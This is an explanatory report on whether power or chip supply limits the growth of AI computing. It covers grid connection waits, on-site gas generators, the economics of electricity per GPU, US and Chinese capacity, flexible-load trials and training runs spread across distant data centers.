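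An input is binding when a little more of it would raise output and a little more of anything else would not. If chips and power were the only inputs, the number of chips a company could run would be the smaller of two numbers:

running chips = min(K, P ÷ p)

The number of AI chips a company can run is limited by both the number delivered and the number its facility can power. Meta's site has 1.8 kW of IT power per GB200, or about 2.5 kW including cooling, using Epoch AI's peak ratio of 1.4. At that rate, a company with 100,000 of these GPUs and a 200 MW supply could run 80,000 of them, leaving 20,000 unused. One more megawatt would let it run another 400, while buying more GPUs would not increase the number running. In practice, the company could run somewhat more than 80,000 by lowering the power limit of every GPU.

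Finished chips sitting in storage suggest a shortage of power, while powered halls with empty racks suggest a shortage of chips. Buyers should also pay a premium for whatever is scarce. None of these signs is fully reliable. A company that expects to lack power will order fewer chips, so a power shortage may leave no chips idle. Grid operators mostly handle connection requests in order of application instead of selling places to the highest bidder, so a shortage of connections lengthens waiting times but hardly affects the price of electricity.

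Epoch AI's guess that a fifth of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running is also weak evidence, because it is based on an assumed installation time, not a count of chips waiting for electricity.

### The case that power binds

To support their claim about power, Ardestani and colleagues compare the tens of gigawatts that OpenAI alone has announced plans for with the growth in generating capacity of the entire United States, which rose by 41 GW in 2024, from 1,189 GW to 1,230 GW. Meta buys both chips and power, so its engineers are in a good position to judge. But they measured how best to use a fixed power supply, and they give no figures for idle chips or postponed orders.

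Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that his problem at the time was "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He said he was short of "warm shells", which are data center buildings with power and other services ready for servers. Building one takes electricians and transformers as well as electricity. Nadella was describing a shortage of finished buildings near a power supply, and he did not say how many chips were idle.

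*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) collects statements from other company leaders. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that every data center in the future will be power-limited, and Sam Altman told Congress that the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. Only Zuckerberg's remark is about a choice his company had already faced. Huang's is true of any full data center that has more work than it can handle, even in a year when chips are scarce.

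Waiting times are better evidence. The median wait for US power plants connecting to the grid rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Gillett. Waits are longer on PJM's grid in the eastern United States, where the time from a plant's application to commercial operation rose from under two years in 2008 to more than eight years in 2025, according to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026).

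Those figures are for power plants waiting to feed electricity into the grid. Data centers apply separately to draw power from it. European sites of 100 MW or more take an average of 6.1 years to connect, according to a survey by the power equipment supplier AVK in TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*. Only 1% of data centers get connected within a year, and AVK expects the average for large sites to fall only to 5.6 years by 2031. When choosing a site, 49% of respondents considered connection time and 22% considered the cost of electricity, which is consistent with connections being scarcer than energy. AVK has a commercial interest in long waits because they lead customers to generate their own power, so grid operators' records would be stronger evidence.

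The length of a queue can also exaggerate a shortage. In Texas, large users had asked to connect about 226 GW by December 2025, up from 63 GW a year earlier, according to Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025). Data centers accounted for 73% of the requests, or about 165 GW. Ostrovsky estimates that all US AI data centers might need 100 GW in 2030 if current growth continues. Many of the Texas requests will therefore not become buildings this decade. They can still cause delays, because a first-come, first-served queue makes serious projects wait behind doubtful ones.

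### A shortage of connections more than of energy

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity overall and that the difficulty is getting it to the right places. Before connecting a new plant or data center, a grid operator has to study how it will change power flows on existing lines and whether those lines need upgrades. The studies have a long backlog. The upgrades take longer because critical grid equipment takes several years to be delivered, according to Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*. Meeting projected demand would take about 8,000 km of new high-voltage lines a year, roughly ten times the current pace.

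Part of the reason is that US electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years, and utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", as the consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune (quoted in Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

A grid can also have enough energy over a year but not enough power at every hour, as electricity prices in Texas show. From December 2020 to September 2025, the state's maximum solar output rose from 4 GW to 29.8 GW, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Power at 1 p.m. was worth 93% as much as power in the day's most expensive hour in 2020, but only 39% as much by 2025. Power had become plentiful at midday, when a new data center could easily have used it, but not in the evening.

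Grid operators therefore plan for the hours of highest demand. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available at those times. The most recent auction reached the maximum price allowed and still fell 6 GW short of PJM's reliability target, the first such shortfall in its history. Capacity is short for only a small number of hours, and for most of the year the same grid has idle plants.

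### What the counts of delayed projects measure

Several widely quoted figures suggest that about half of all US data center projects are in trouble, but they measure different things.

- Allianz reported in May 2026 that developers had delayed or cancelled half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026. The figure combines capacity that will arrive late with capacity that will never arrive.
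- Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will come online, as Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports. This is a forecast of what developers will build.
- Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines that developers are counting on, according to Arshad. She is counting projects, not gigawatts, and a project that opens six months late is on her list.

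Goldman Sachs gives the same percentages for the share of projects that succeed as Marsh gives for the share that run late. None of the three figures separates electricity from other causes. Martucci names local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment, all of which can affect a site with a secure power supply.

The plans are also very ambitious. A developer may announce several gigawatts and build them in stages, and a reporter for The Information who toured US construction sites found that many multi-gigawatt projects will not reach full power for years. When projects miss their announced dates, growth is slower than developers hoped but can still be fast.

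### Growth rates are not amounts

The insurance broker Howden found that power to data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2% a year. Arshad accurately reports this as demand growing ten times faster than the grid. This compares growth rates, but it is easy to misread as saying that data centers need ten times as much power as the grid can supply.

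Data centers used about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. At 19% annual growth, their use rises by about 1% of grid capacity a year, half as much as the grid itself grows. If both rates continued, data centers' yearly growth would equal the grid's around 2030, when their share would be about 11%. That would be a serious problem, because other users' demand is growing too, and because a gigawatt of solar panels adds to grid capacity without supplying a gigawatt around the clock.

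Howden also calculated that for data centers to stay at 5% of grid capacity through 2030, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from outside the grid. Howden considers this scenario unlikely, but it indicates how fast demand is growing.

### What a GPU costs and what its power costs

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in the essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky reasons that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably also afford expensive power.

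A GB200 GPU that runs at full draw all year, using 2.5 kW of facility power, consumes 21,900 kWh. Multiplying the chip's power by Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 gives nearly the same facility draw. A standard rack of 72 GPUs costs an estimated $3.7 million, or about $51,000 per GPU. Spread over five years, that is $10,300 a year.

| Power supply | Price per kWh | Electricity per GPU per year | Share of yearly hardware cost |
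|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power in Houston | $0.055 | $1,200 | 12% |
| Twice the Houston price | $0.11 | $2,400 | 23% |
| Solar and batteries in West Texas | $0.27 | $5,900 | 58% |

Doubling the Houston electricity price would raise the combined cost of hardware and electricity by about 10%. Total costs would rise by a smaller percentage, because the site also needs buildings and cooling. Chips make up 60% to 70% of a data center's capital cost, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*.

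Paying five times as much for power can cost less than waiting for a grid connection. At the H100 rental price of $2.40 an hour, a GB200 that does 2.4 times as much work would earn about $50,000 a year. Powering it with solar and batteries costs $4,700 a year more than using Houston grid power. Even if only a fifth of the rent were profit, waiting a year for the grid would lose about $10,000, roughly the extra cost of two years of solar power with batteries.

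The same holds for generating equipment. The three largest makers of gas turbines expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines totaling around 100 GW, or $1 per watt. The turbine capacity for one GPU therefore costs about $2,500, which is 5% of the GPU's share of the rack's cost. AI companies could pay twice as much for turbines with little effect on their budgets.

This shows that they are willing to pay, but not that anyone can deliver on time. The turbine makers together invest only about $5 billion a year across all their divisions, and a new factory takes time to build. Offering more money also does little to speed up connection studies or transmission line permits. The cost argument is convincing over five years or more but much weaker over one or two, which is why Ostrovsky can expect US power supply to keep up and still describe grid connections as a bottleneck.

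So far the expansion has not stalled. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year) and the record for computing capacity every seven (3.3-fold). The ratio between these growth rates is close to the 40% annual gain in chip efficiency. A tight limit on power should have slowed this growth. But the richest and best-prepared developers set these records, and a shortage would hit smaller companies first.

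### Chips, memory and packaging

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 and needed to know whether its customers would be able to use the chips. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, chairman C.C. Wei said he had asked the cloud companies about electricity. They told him that they had begun arranging their power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. TSMC also checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no serious problem.

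A cloud company has a reason to tell its supplier this, since it wants TSMC to build more factories. TSMC's sales are stronger evidence. In October 2026 Wei still saw a large gap between supply and demand and expected revenue in dollars to grow by about 44% for the year, according to *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The company forecast a gross margin of 65% to 67% for the fourth quarter. If customers had large and growing stocks of chips they could not power, they would probably have cut their orders or bargained harder on price.

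A finished AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Both were in short supply. TSMC used to spend less than 10% of its investment budget on packaging and now spends 10% to 20% on packaging, mask-making and related work. Buyers were paying a premium for memory, as PJM was for peak capacity. Wei expected higher memory prices to leave sales of personal computers and phones almost flat in 2026.

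Money could also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But in August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### The United States and China

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy and the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors. Broadly, China is short of chips and the United States is short of energy.

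China added 434 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, according to Tech Trenches. That is not directly comparable with the 53 GW of US additions, which include storage and gas plants. But even if the Chinese plants averaged only 15% of their rated power, they would supply an average of 65 GW, about twice the roughly 30 GW needed by all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Electricity in some regions of China costs almost exactly the same as in Houston. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives an average price of $56 per megawatt-hour in those regions in 2025, down from about $91 in 2022. China's advantage is that a developer can get a large supply quickly.

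Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example of what Chinese companies can do with that supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, company statements and chip supply that the site has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the xAI site in Tennessee that now belongs to SpaceX. The computing figures for Colossus 2 below are calculated from that percentage.

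| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Computing capacity in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | about 1.2 million |
| H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | about 480 | about 1,200 |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but 7% of the computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. This 2.5-fold gap in computing per watt matches an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Nvidia's latest chips, cited in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. With equal power, a Chinese site would do about 40% as much computing as an American one.

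There are signs that Huawei had more power at Horinger than it could use. The substation can supply 304 MW, while the buildings in operation need 200 to 240 MW, including cooling. Epoch AI also assumes that only 76% of the rack space is in use, the reported rate for the wider Horinger development area. Xataka gives the capacity of four buildings, including one that had yet to open, as 286 MW. At 76% use, that would be 217 MW, almost the same as the 216 MW of IT power that Epoch AI projects for these buildings in December 2026. The gap between 286 MW and 216 MW may therefore be racks without chips, although ordinary cooling needs would produce a gap of similar size.

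The construction history is ambiguous too. Building 4 was almost structurally complete in February 2025 but did not start operating until May 2026. Some of its cooling towers were still missing during that time, so satellite images cannot show whether it was waiting for chips. Epoch AI expects the site's IT power to double to 351 MW by early 2028, but its computing capacity to grow by only 74%. The site would then need more power than its current substation can deliver.

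China can afford the electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it cannot make the additional chips. Jensen Huang has argued that China can use four or ten times as many, since its energy is practically free. At $56 per megawatt-hour, Horinger would pay at most $120 million a year for electricity, and five years of that would come to 9% of the site's $6.4 billion capital cost. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that Huawei will produce perhaps 300,000 to 600,000 of its flagship Ascend 910C chips in 2026, each slightly worse for training than a model that Nvidia had deliberately weakened for the Chinese market.

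ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Even if all of this capacity drew as much power per H100-equivalent as the chips at Horinger, it would need only about 6 GW of IT power.

Memory is the main reason for Huawei's low computing output. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei, according to Epoch AI, which expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine over those years. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's computing output in 2028, down from roughly 200 times in 2026. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM, but that only a fifth of its output is usable.

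The same article cites an estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power through remote access to foreign data centers and another fifth from smuggled chips. The United States tightened its rules on chips and remote access in late 2026. Tencent's president said that training of its models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive warned that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, but neither blamed electricity.

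### Which limit binds where

Worldwide in 2026, the supply of chips is more likely than electricity to limit the growth of AI computing. TSMC sold all the advanced chips it could make, at high margins, and nobody has documented enough idle chips to change total computing capacity. Power has mostly determined where companies install the chips and how soon they can switch them on.

In the United States, whether electricity limits a company's AI computing depends on when the company arranged its power. Cloud companies that began doing so five or six years ago can run nearly all the chips they can buy, though there are exceptions, such as Microsoft in late 2025. A developer that applies for a large grid connection now will find that connection the tightest limit on its computing for the next several years, unless it can generate its own power. US projects still move faster than those in most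 other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and in May 2025 the country had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters.

Power could become the main limit as chip factories expand. Morgan Stanley forecasts that US data centers will be 47 GW short of power in 2028, even with on-site gas turbines. This forecast takes demand as given, and the shortfall would be smaller if chip or memory production grew more slowly than expected. After about 2030, there is less reason to expect a lasting electricity shortage in the United States, because buyers can afford new plants and suppliers will have had time to build them.

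In Europe, a large site that applies for a grid connection today may not get it until the early 2030s. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site. The grid is probably not the only reason, because European companies have also invested far less in AI.

In China, chips limit the growth of AI computing, and they probably will for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. If Chinese factories caught up in the number of chips they make but not in the chips' efficiency, each unit of computing would need about 2.5 times as much power as in the United States. China is adding enough generating capacity to supply that power.

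## How do developers get power before the grid can supply it?

A data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, but extending the grid to supply it takes five to ten years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 to 24 months for the data center and three to seven years for new power plants and transmission lines. Most developers that cannot wait generate their own power, usually from gas. Others get connected sooner by agreeing to draw less when the grid is short of power, or spread their computing over several sites that each need less power. Solar panels with large batteries are also an option, but an expensive one.

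### Gas generators on site

Gas turbines and gas engines are factory-built units that a developer can install in rows beside a data center. They need a gas supply and an air permit but no new transmission line. According to Ostrovsky, xAI used turbines to bring Colossus 1, a 140 MW data center in Memphis, online in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that by October 2025 the site was using grid power at off-peak times and its own generators at peak times.

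Few developers can now buy turbines that quickly. Orders worldwide exceed 100 GW, manufacturers have the capacity to build 60 to 70 GW, and the average delivery time in the United States has reached six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. If the capacity figure is annual, factories could build 100 GW in under two years, so limited capacity cannot explain the whole wait. Parts shortages probably add to it. Some turbine blades take 60 to 90 weeks to make, and Elon Musk's companies have started making their own.

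Some AI companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by getting their own generators. xAI installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi that can produce up to 400 MW in total. SpaceX bought APR Energy, which owns more than 1 GW of generators on trailers. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Abilene site, acquired 29 turbines with a combined output of up to 986 MW. That would roughly cover the site's 824 MW of IT power if cooling and losses added only 20%. But according to Xie and colleagues, only about 360 MW of on-site gas turbines had permits at Abilene, so a developer may own more turbines than it is allowed to run at a site.

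Anthropic reportedly took over another company's place in the queue for generators. OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, had ordered the machines about two years earlier and then needed more financing. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for the gas-fired generators, which total 1.7 GW, according to a Financial Times story relayed in CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. Reuters could not verify the story. The machines are heavy-duty Caterpillar generators, though some headlines called them turbines.

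The reported price is $2 per watt, twice what the big turbine makers expect to earn per watt, but it also includes engineering and construction. At 2.5 kW of facility power per GB200, the generators would cost $5,000 per GPU, about a tenth of the GPU's share of the rack price.

The cost per kilowatt-hour depends on how long the generators stay in use. Ignoring interest and repairs, generators that cost $2 per watt add 2.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour if they run constantly for ten years, or 7.6 cents if they run constantly for three. Fuel would add about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour if gas cost $4 per million British thermal units and the generator converted 40% of the gas's energy into electricity.

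Analysts expect gas prices in some markets to more than triple by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on natural gas turbines*. In the example above, a tripling would raise the yearly fuel bill for 1.7 GW from about $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. That would add about $1,500 a year per GB200, or 3% of the $50,000 that the GPU might earn in rent. An AI company could absorb this increase much more easily than the households and factories that buy gas in the same market.

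Most developers see on-site gas as a bridge until the grid connection arrives. NVIDIA and Emerald AI (2026) argue that a site that stays off the grid permanently leaves equipment underused and pays more for computing in the long run. Both companies sell products for grid-connected sites, but their argument is sound because an isolated site needs spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns. A connected site can use the grid as its backup and save its own generators for hours when the grid is short of power.

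### Pollution near the turbines

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases. In a 2025 analysis for TIME magazine, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed its turbines. Ostrovsky writes that the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Traffic, weather and other industry also affect the readings, so the turbines may not have caused all of the increase, but turbines without controls are a likely source.

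The county health department had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not yet need a permit. In July 2025 it granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines, which the company said would have modern emission controls. The dispute has since moved to Mississippi, where the Southern Environmental Law Center is challenging the emissions permits for xAI's converted jet engines.

Local pollution depends heavily on the location and the equipment. Many data centers are far from densely populated areas, and a site that runs its generators only until the grid can supply it pollutes for less time.

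### Why a grid built for peaks has room

A grid needs enough equipment to meet demand in the year's few peak hours, so much of that equipment is idle at other times. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), found that average demand is 53% of the peak in 22 US grid areas that account for 95% of the country's peak demand. One gas plant in Maryland produces 2% of the electricity it could in a year.

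A new customer can use this idle capacity if it cuts its draw at the peaks. Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW and a new data center cluster wants a constant 10 GW. The cluster can run at full power when everyone else uses 85 GW, but it has to drop to 5 GW when they use 95 GW.

Norris and colleagues made this calculation with hourly demand from 2016 to 2024:

share of energy cut = Σ max(0, D_h + L − D_max) ÷ (L × 8,760)

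D_h is existing demand in hour h, L is the constant new load, and D_max is the highest demand seen in that season over the nine years. The sum covers the 8,760 hours of a year. For each grid area, they looked for the value of L at which the cuts, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

| Share of the new load's yearly energy cut | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
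|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 h |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 h |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 h |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 h |

The percentages refer to energy, not time. A cut of 0.25% is as much energy as the new load would lose in 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Spread over 85 hours, it averages a reduction of about a quarter, and in nearly 90% of those hours the load keeps at least half its power.

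A data center would give up little by accepting these terms. A GB200 that earns $50,000 a year would lose about $125 of that to a 0.25% cut, while each year of waiting for a connection costs it the full $50,000. An earlier connection is a much better reward than the payments utilities have long offered customers for cutting their draw at peak times. Few data centers took part in those programs, because the payments were small and the data centers' contracts penalized them for interrupted service.

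Grid operators have begun to let data centers connect sooner if they meet certain conditions. PJM's board approved a framework under which they must either bring new generation or accept early power cuts, according to Latitude Media. Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) recommend that US states define flexible large loads as a separate class for connection procedures, electricity rates and demand forecasts.

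The main objection to the 76 GW figure is that the study ignores transmission. It assumes power can flow freely within each grid area, but a new site can overload a local line even when the region has plenty of power. Norris and colleagues warn against reading the result as an accurate estimate of how much load the system can add. They also leave out how long power plants take to start and how fast they can change their output.

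The estimate may overstate spare capacity for two reasons. The researchers applied the summer limit to April, May, September and October, when operators often shut plants down for maintenance. They also averaged the cuts over nine years, so a year of extreme weather would require more cuts. The estimate may also understate spare capacity, because the researchers ignored the reserve that grids hold above their highest recorded demand and assumed a constant load. A data center whose draw varies would need fewer cuts. The estimate is good evidence that power plants have spare capacity for most of the year, but each site still needs its own study of the local lines.

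### Trials with real AI clusters

Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling data centers' power draw, tested whether AI work can tolerate such cuts. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's May 2025 trial on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in Phoenix. On two days of the trial, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours around the local utilities' peak demand and took 15 minutes to ramp down and up again.

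Emerald AI and its partners first sorted the jobs by how much they could slow down, on average, over three to six hours. The software then lowered the GPUs' power limits, paused jobs or moved them to fewer GPUs.

| Allowed slowdown | Jobs in the trial |
|---|---|
| None | Inference that has to respond at once |
| Up to 10% | Some less urgent inference |
| Up to 25% | Fine-tuning of existing models, some inference |
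| Up to 50% | Training from scratch, fine-tuning, some inference |

Operators can delay training and non-urgent inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, but not live chat, streaming or other real-time services.

No job slowed beyond its limit in 33 experiments, but the limits were generous. In one of the four job mixes, 20 of the 32 servers ran jobs that were allowed to slow by half. Emerald AI had also measured in advance how each job would respond to less power.

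The measurements covered the GPUs, which take about 57% of IT power. If the rest of the equipment had kept drawing the same power, a 25% cut in GPU power would have lowered IT power by 14%. The actual reduction in IT power was probably between 14% and 25%, since pausing a job also idles the processors and network equipment that support it.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more demanding trial in London. It ran for five days on a 130 kW cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs and tracked the power of whole racks. The software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. National Grid, which runs Britain's transmission lines, and the research institute EPRI sent requests modeled on real events, including the surge in demand when football viewers put their kettles on during a break in the match.

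In a replay of a 2019 emergency that followed a lightning strike, the cluster received no warning and cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. Other tests required cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. The cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets, and high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed the others. The jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch inference, and did not include live services, which would have been hard to slow.

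Live services can instead send some of their work to another site. The same team linked two 60 kW clusters of 80 H100s each, one in Virginia and one in Chicago. When they capped the Virginia GPUs at 375 W for three hours, about a tenth of the requests moved to Chicago, where power draw rose by 3.1 kW. In Virginia, the average wait for the first piece of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, too little for a user to notice. The requests came from a benchmarking tool rather than real customers. Moving work this way also requires spare GPUs at the other site and a grid there that isn't short of power at the same time.

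Emerald AI employs most of both papers' authors, though utilities and EPRI took part and set many of the requirements. A larger uncertainty is whether the results would hold at full scale. The London cluster's 30% cut came to about 40 kW, while a gigawatt site would have to cut its draw by hundreds of megawatts and adjust its cooling along with its chips.

A site that devotes all its GPUs to one large training run has no low-priority jobs to pause, so it would have to slow the whole run to use less power. Meta found that lowering the GPUs' power limit from 1,200 W to 900 W slows them by 12%, so three hours at the lower limit would delay the run by about 22 minutes. The site's total draw would fall by well under the 25% cut in the GPU limit, because the other equipment keeps running.

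Some companies already use this kind of flexibility commercially. Norris and colleagues report that Google has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several US regions, Europe and Taiwan. In 2026, Google announced more than 1 GW of capacity to cut its power draw on request, according to *Google, Nvidia, and Emerald AI launch Alliance to advance data centers* (Hale, 2026). The alliance, founded in September, promotes faster grid connections for flexible sites.

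Data centers may find it harder to adjust their power use as AI companies use more of their power to serve customers. EPRI, cited by Norris and colleagues, estimates that inference accounts for 60% of a model's yearly energy use and training for 30% to 40%.

### Batteries in place of a cut

A grid operator needs the site to draw less from the grid, but doesn't need the chips to slow down. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists discharging storage and running on-site generators, alongside shifting computing work, as ways to reduce that draw. With a charged battery, the chips can keep running at full speed.

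For a 1 GW site, an average cut in the Duke study would require:

1 GW × 26% × 1.7 h = 0.44 GWh

The five-minute backup battery of such a site holds 0.08 GWh, so it could cover a 26% cut for less than 20 minutes, leaving no backup if the grid then failed. A four-hour battery, with 4 GWh, would easily handle the average event and, if it lost no energy, could cover even the hardest combination of the requests in the London trial, a 40% cut for ten hours.

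Batteries suit short peaks in demand and live services, which cannot be paused. When a cut in grid power lasts most of a day, pausing training or running a generator is cheaper than buying storage that the site would rarely use in full. Pollution rules often limit how many hours a site's emergency diesel generators may run, though.

### One training run across distant sites

A developer that cannot get several gigawatts at one site can look for a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites. For a training run, those sites have to work together as a single computer. In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States (a dozen in the study's subtitle). Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would link the sites in a ring.

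The design uses data parallelism, in which the sites divide each batch of data and combine their results, as the GPUs in one data center do. Each site's share depends on its computing power. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI's example is a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained for about 100 days on 3.7 million GPUs. The run would take 5×10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. It would need about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To keep the delay to at most 5%, the sites would have to exchange their results for each update in about a quarter of a second.

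exchange time = length × delay per km + bits to send ÷ bandwidth

Light takes 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, or 24 milliseconds to travel the whole ring. If each parameter's update takes 16 bits, the model's updates total 1.15×10^15 bits. A link of 6 petabits (6×10^15 bits) per second sends them in 192 milliseconds, so the total time, including travel, is 216 milliseconds.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but fiber costs far less than chips. Laying the cable would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, for a total of $410 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

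Power is the weaker part of the plan. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants are unlikely to supply that much capacity, and uses them only to show that power is available in the area. Such plants sit idle because they are held in reserve for peak demand, so the sites would have to cut their draw at peak times. If one site slowed down, the other 22 would have to wait for it at every update, unless the operator gave it a smaller share of each batch. A heat wave across the eastern states could slow many of the sites at once.

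Epoch AI expects companies to enlarge single sites before linking distant ones. Crusoe, for example, says its 1.8 GW project in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW. A long-distance network adds points of failure and makes it harder to schedule work and save checkpoints. Each site also needs its own permits and construction workers, and the fiber between sites has to cross state lines. A single campus can run any training method, but a distributed one would perform worse if a future method required much more communication.

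The grid makes it difficult to power a training run of more than 10 GW at a single campus. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, and the highest-capacity transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to split runs of more than 10 GW among sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

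Companies are already linking distant data centers. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its new Atlanta data center would join one in Wisconsin to form a "massive supercomputer", according to Fortune (2025). Newer training methods also make distance less of a problem. Developers now use much of their computing power to have models generate practice answers, which sites can do with far less communication than the training run Epoch AI used as a worst case.

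### Reactors and other countries

Nuclear power will come too late for most sites now under construction. Constellation Energy aims to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in 2027 to supply Microsoft, and NextEra aims to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in early 2029, with Google as the main customer. Kairos Power promised Google its first new reactor by 2030.

Moving abroad helps only in certain places. Song and colleagues compare the time from planning a data center to connecting it:

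| Region | Lead time | Construction cost per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 2 years | $6–7 million |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | $10–11 million |
| Sydney | 3 years | $11–12 million |
| Atlanta | 5 years | $10–11 million |
| Northern Virginia, London, Frankfurt | 7 years | $11–14 million |
| Tokyo, Amsterdam | 10 years | $11–18 million |

A company waiting for a grid connection in Virginia could save nearly as much time by moving to Texas as by moving to India. Mumbai is also a smaller market, with about 1 GW of planned capacity compared with 10 GW in Dallas. Grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Canadian province of Alberta have paused new applications.

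### Build times at gigawatt sites

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the construction of large US sites. It measures construction time from the first visible land clearing or building work until facility power reaches 1 GW. If it cannot see when a building starts operating, it assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is finished, provided that cooling and power equipment are in place. The dates are approximate because months can pass between permits or clear images.

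Two of the largest sites reached about 1 GW of facility power within two and a half years. xAI acquired the building for Colossus 2 in March 2025, and by November 2026 the site had 946 MW of IT power, or about 1.3 GW with cooling. It therefore passed 1 GW in at most 20 months, helped by starting with an existing warehouse. Crusoe began construction at Abilene in June 2024. By November 2026, 29 months later, the site had 824 MW of IT power, or 1.0 to 1.15 GW with cooling, depending on how much power the cooling uses.

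Developers that start now may struggle to match these times. Gas turbines now take an average of six years to arrive, more than three times as long as xAI took to get Colossus 2 past a gigawatt.

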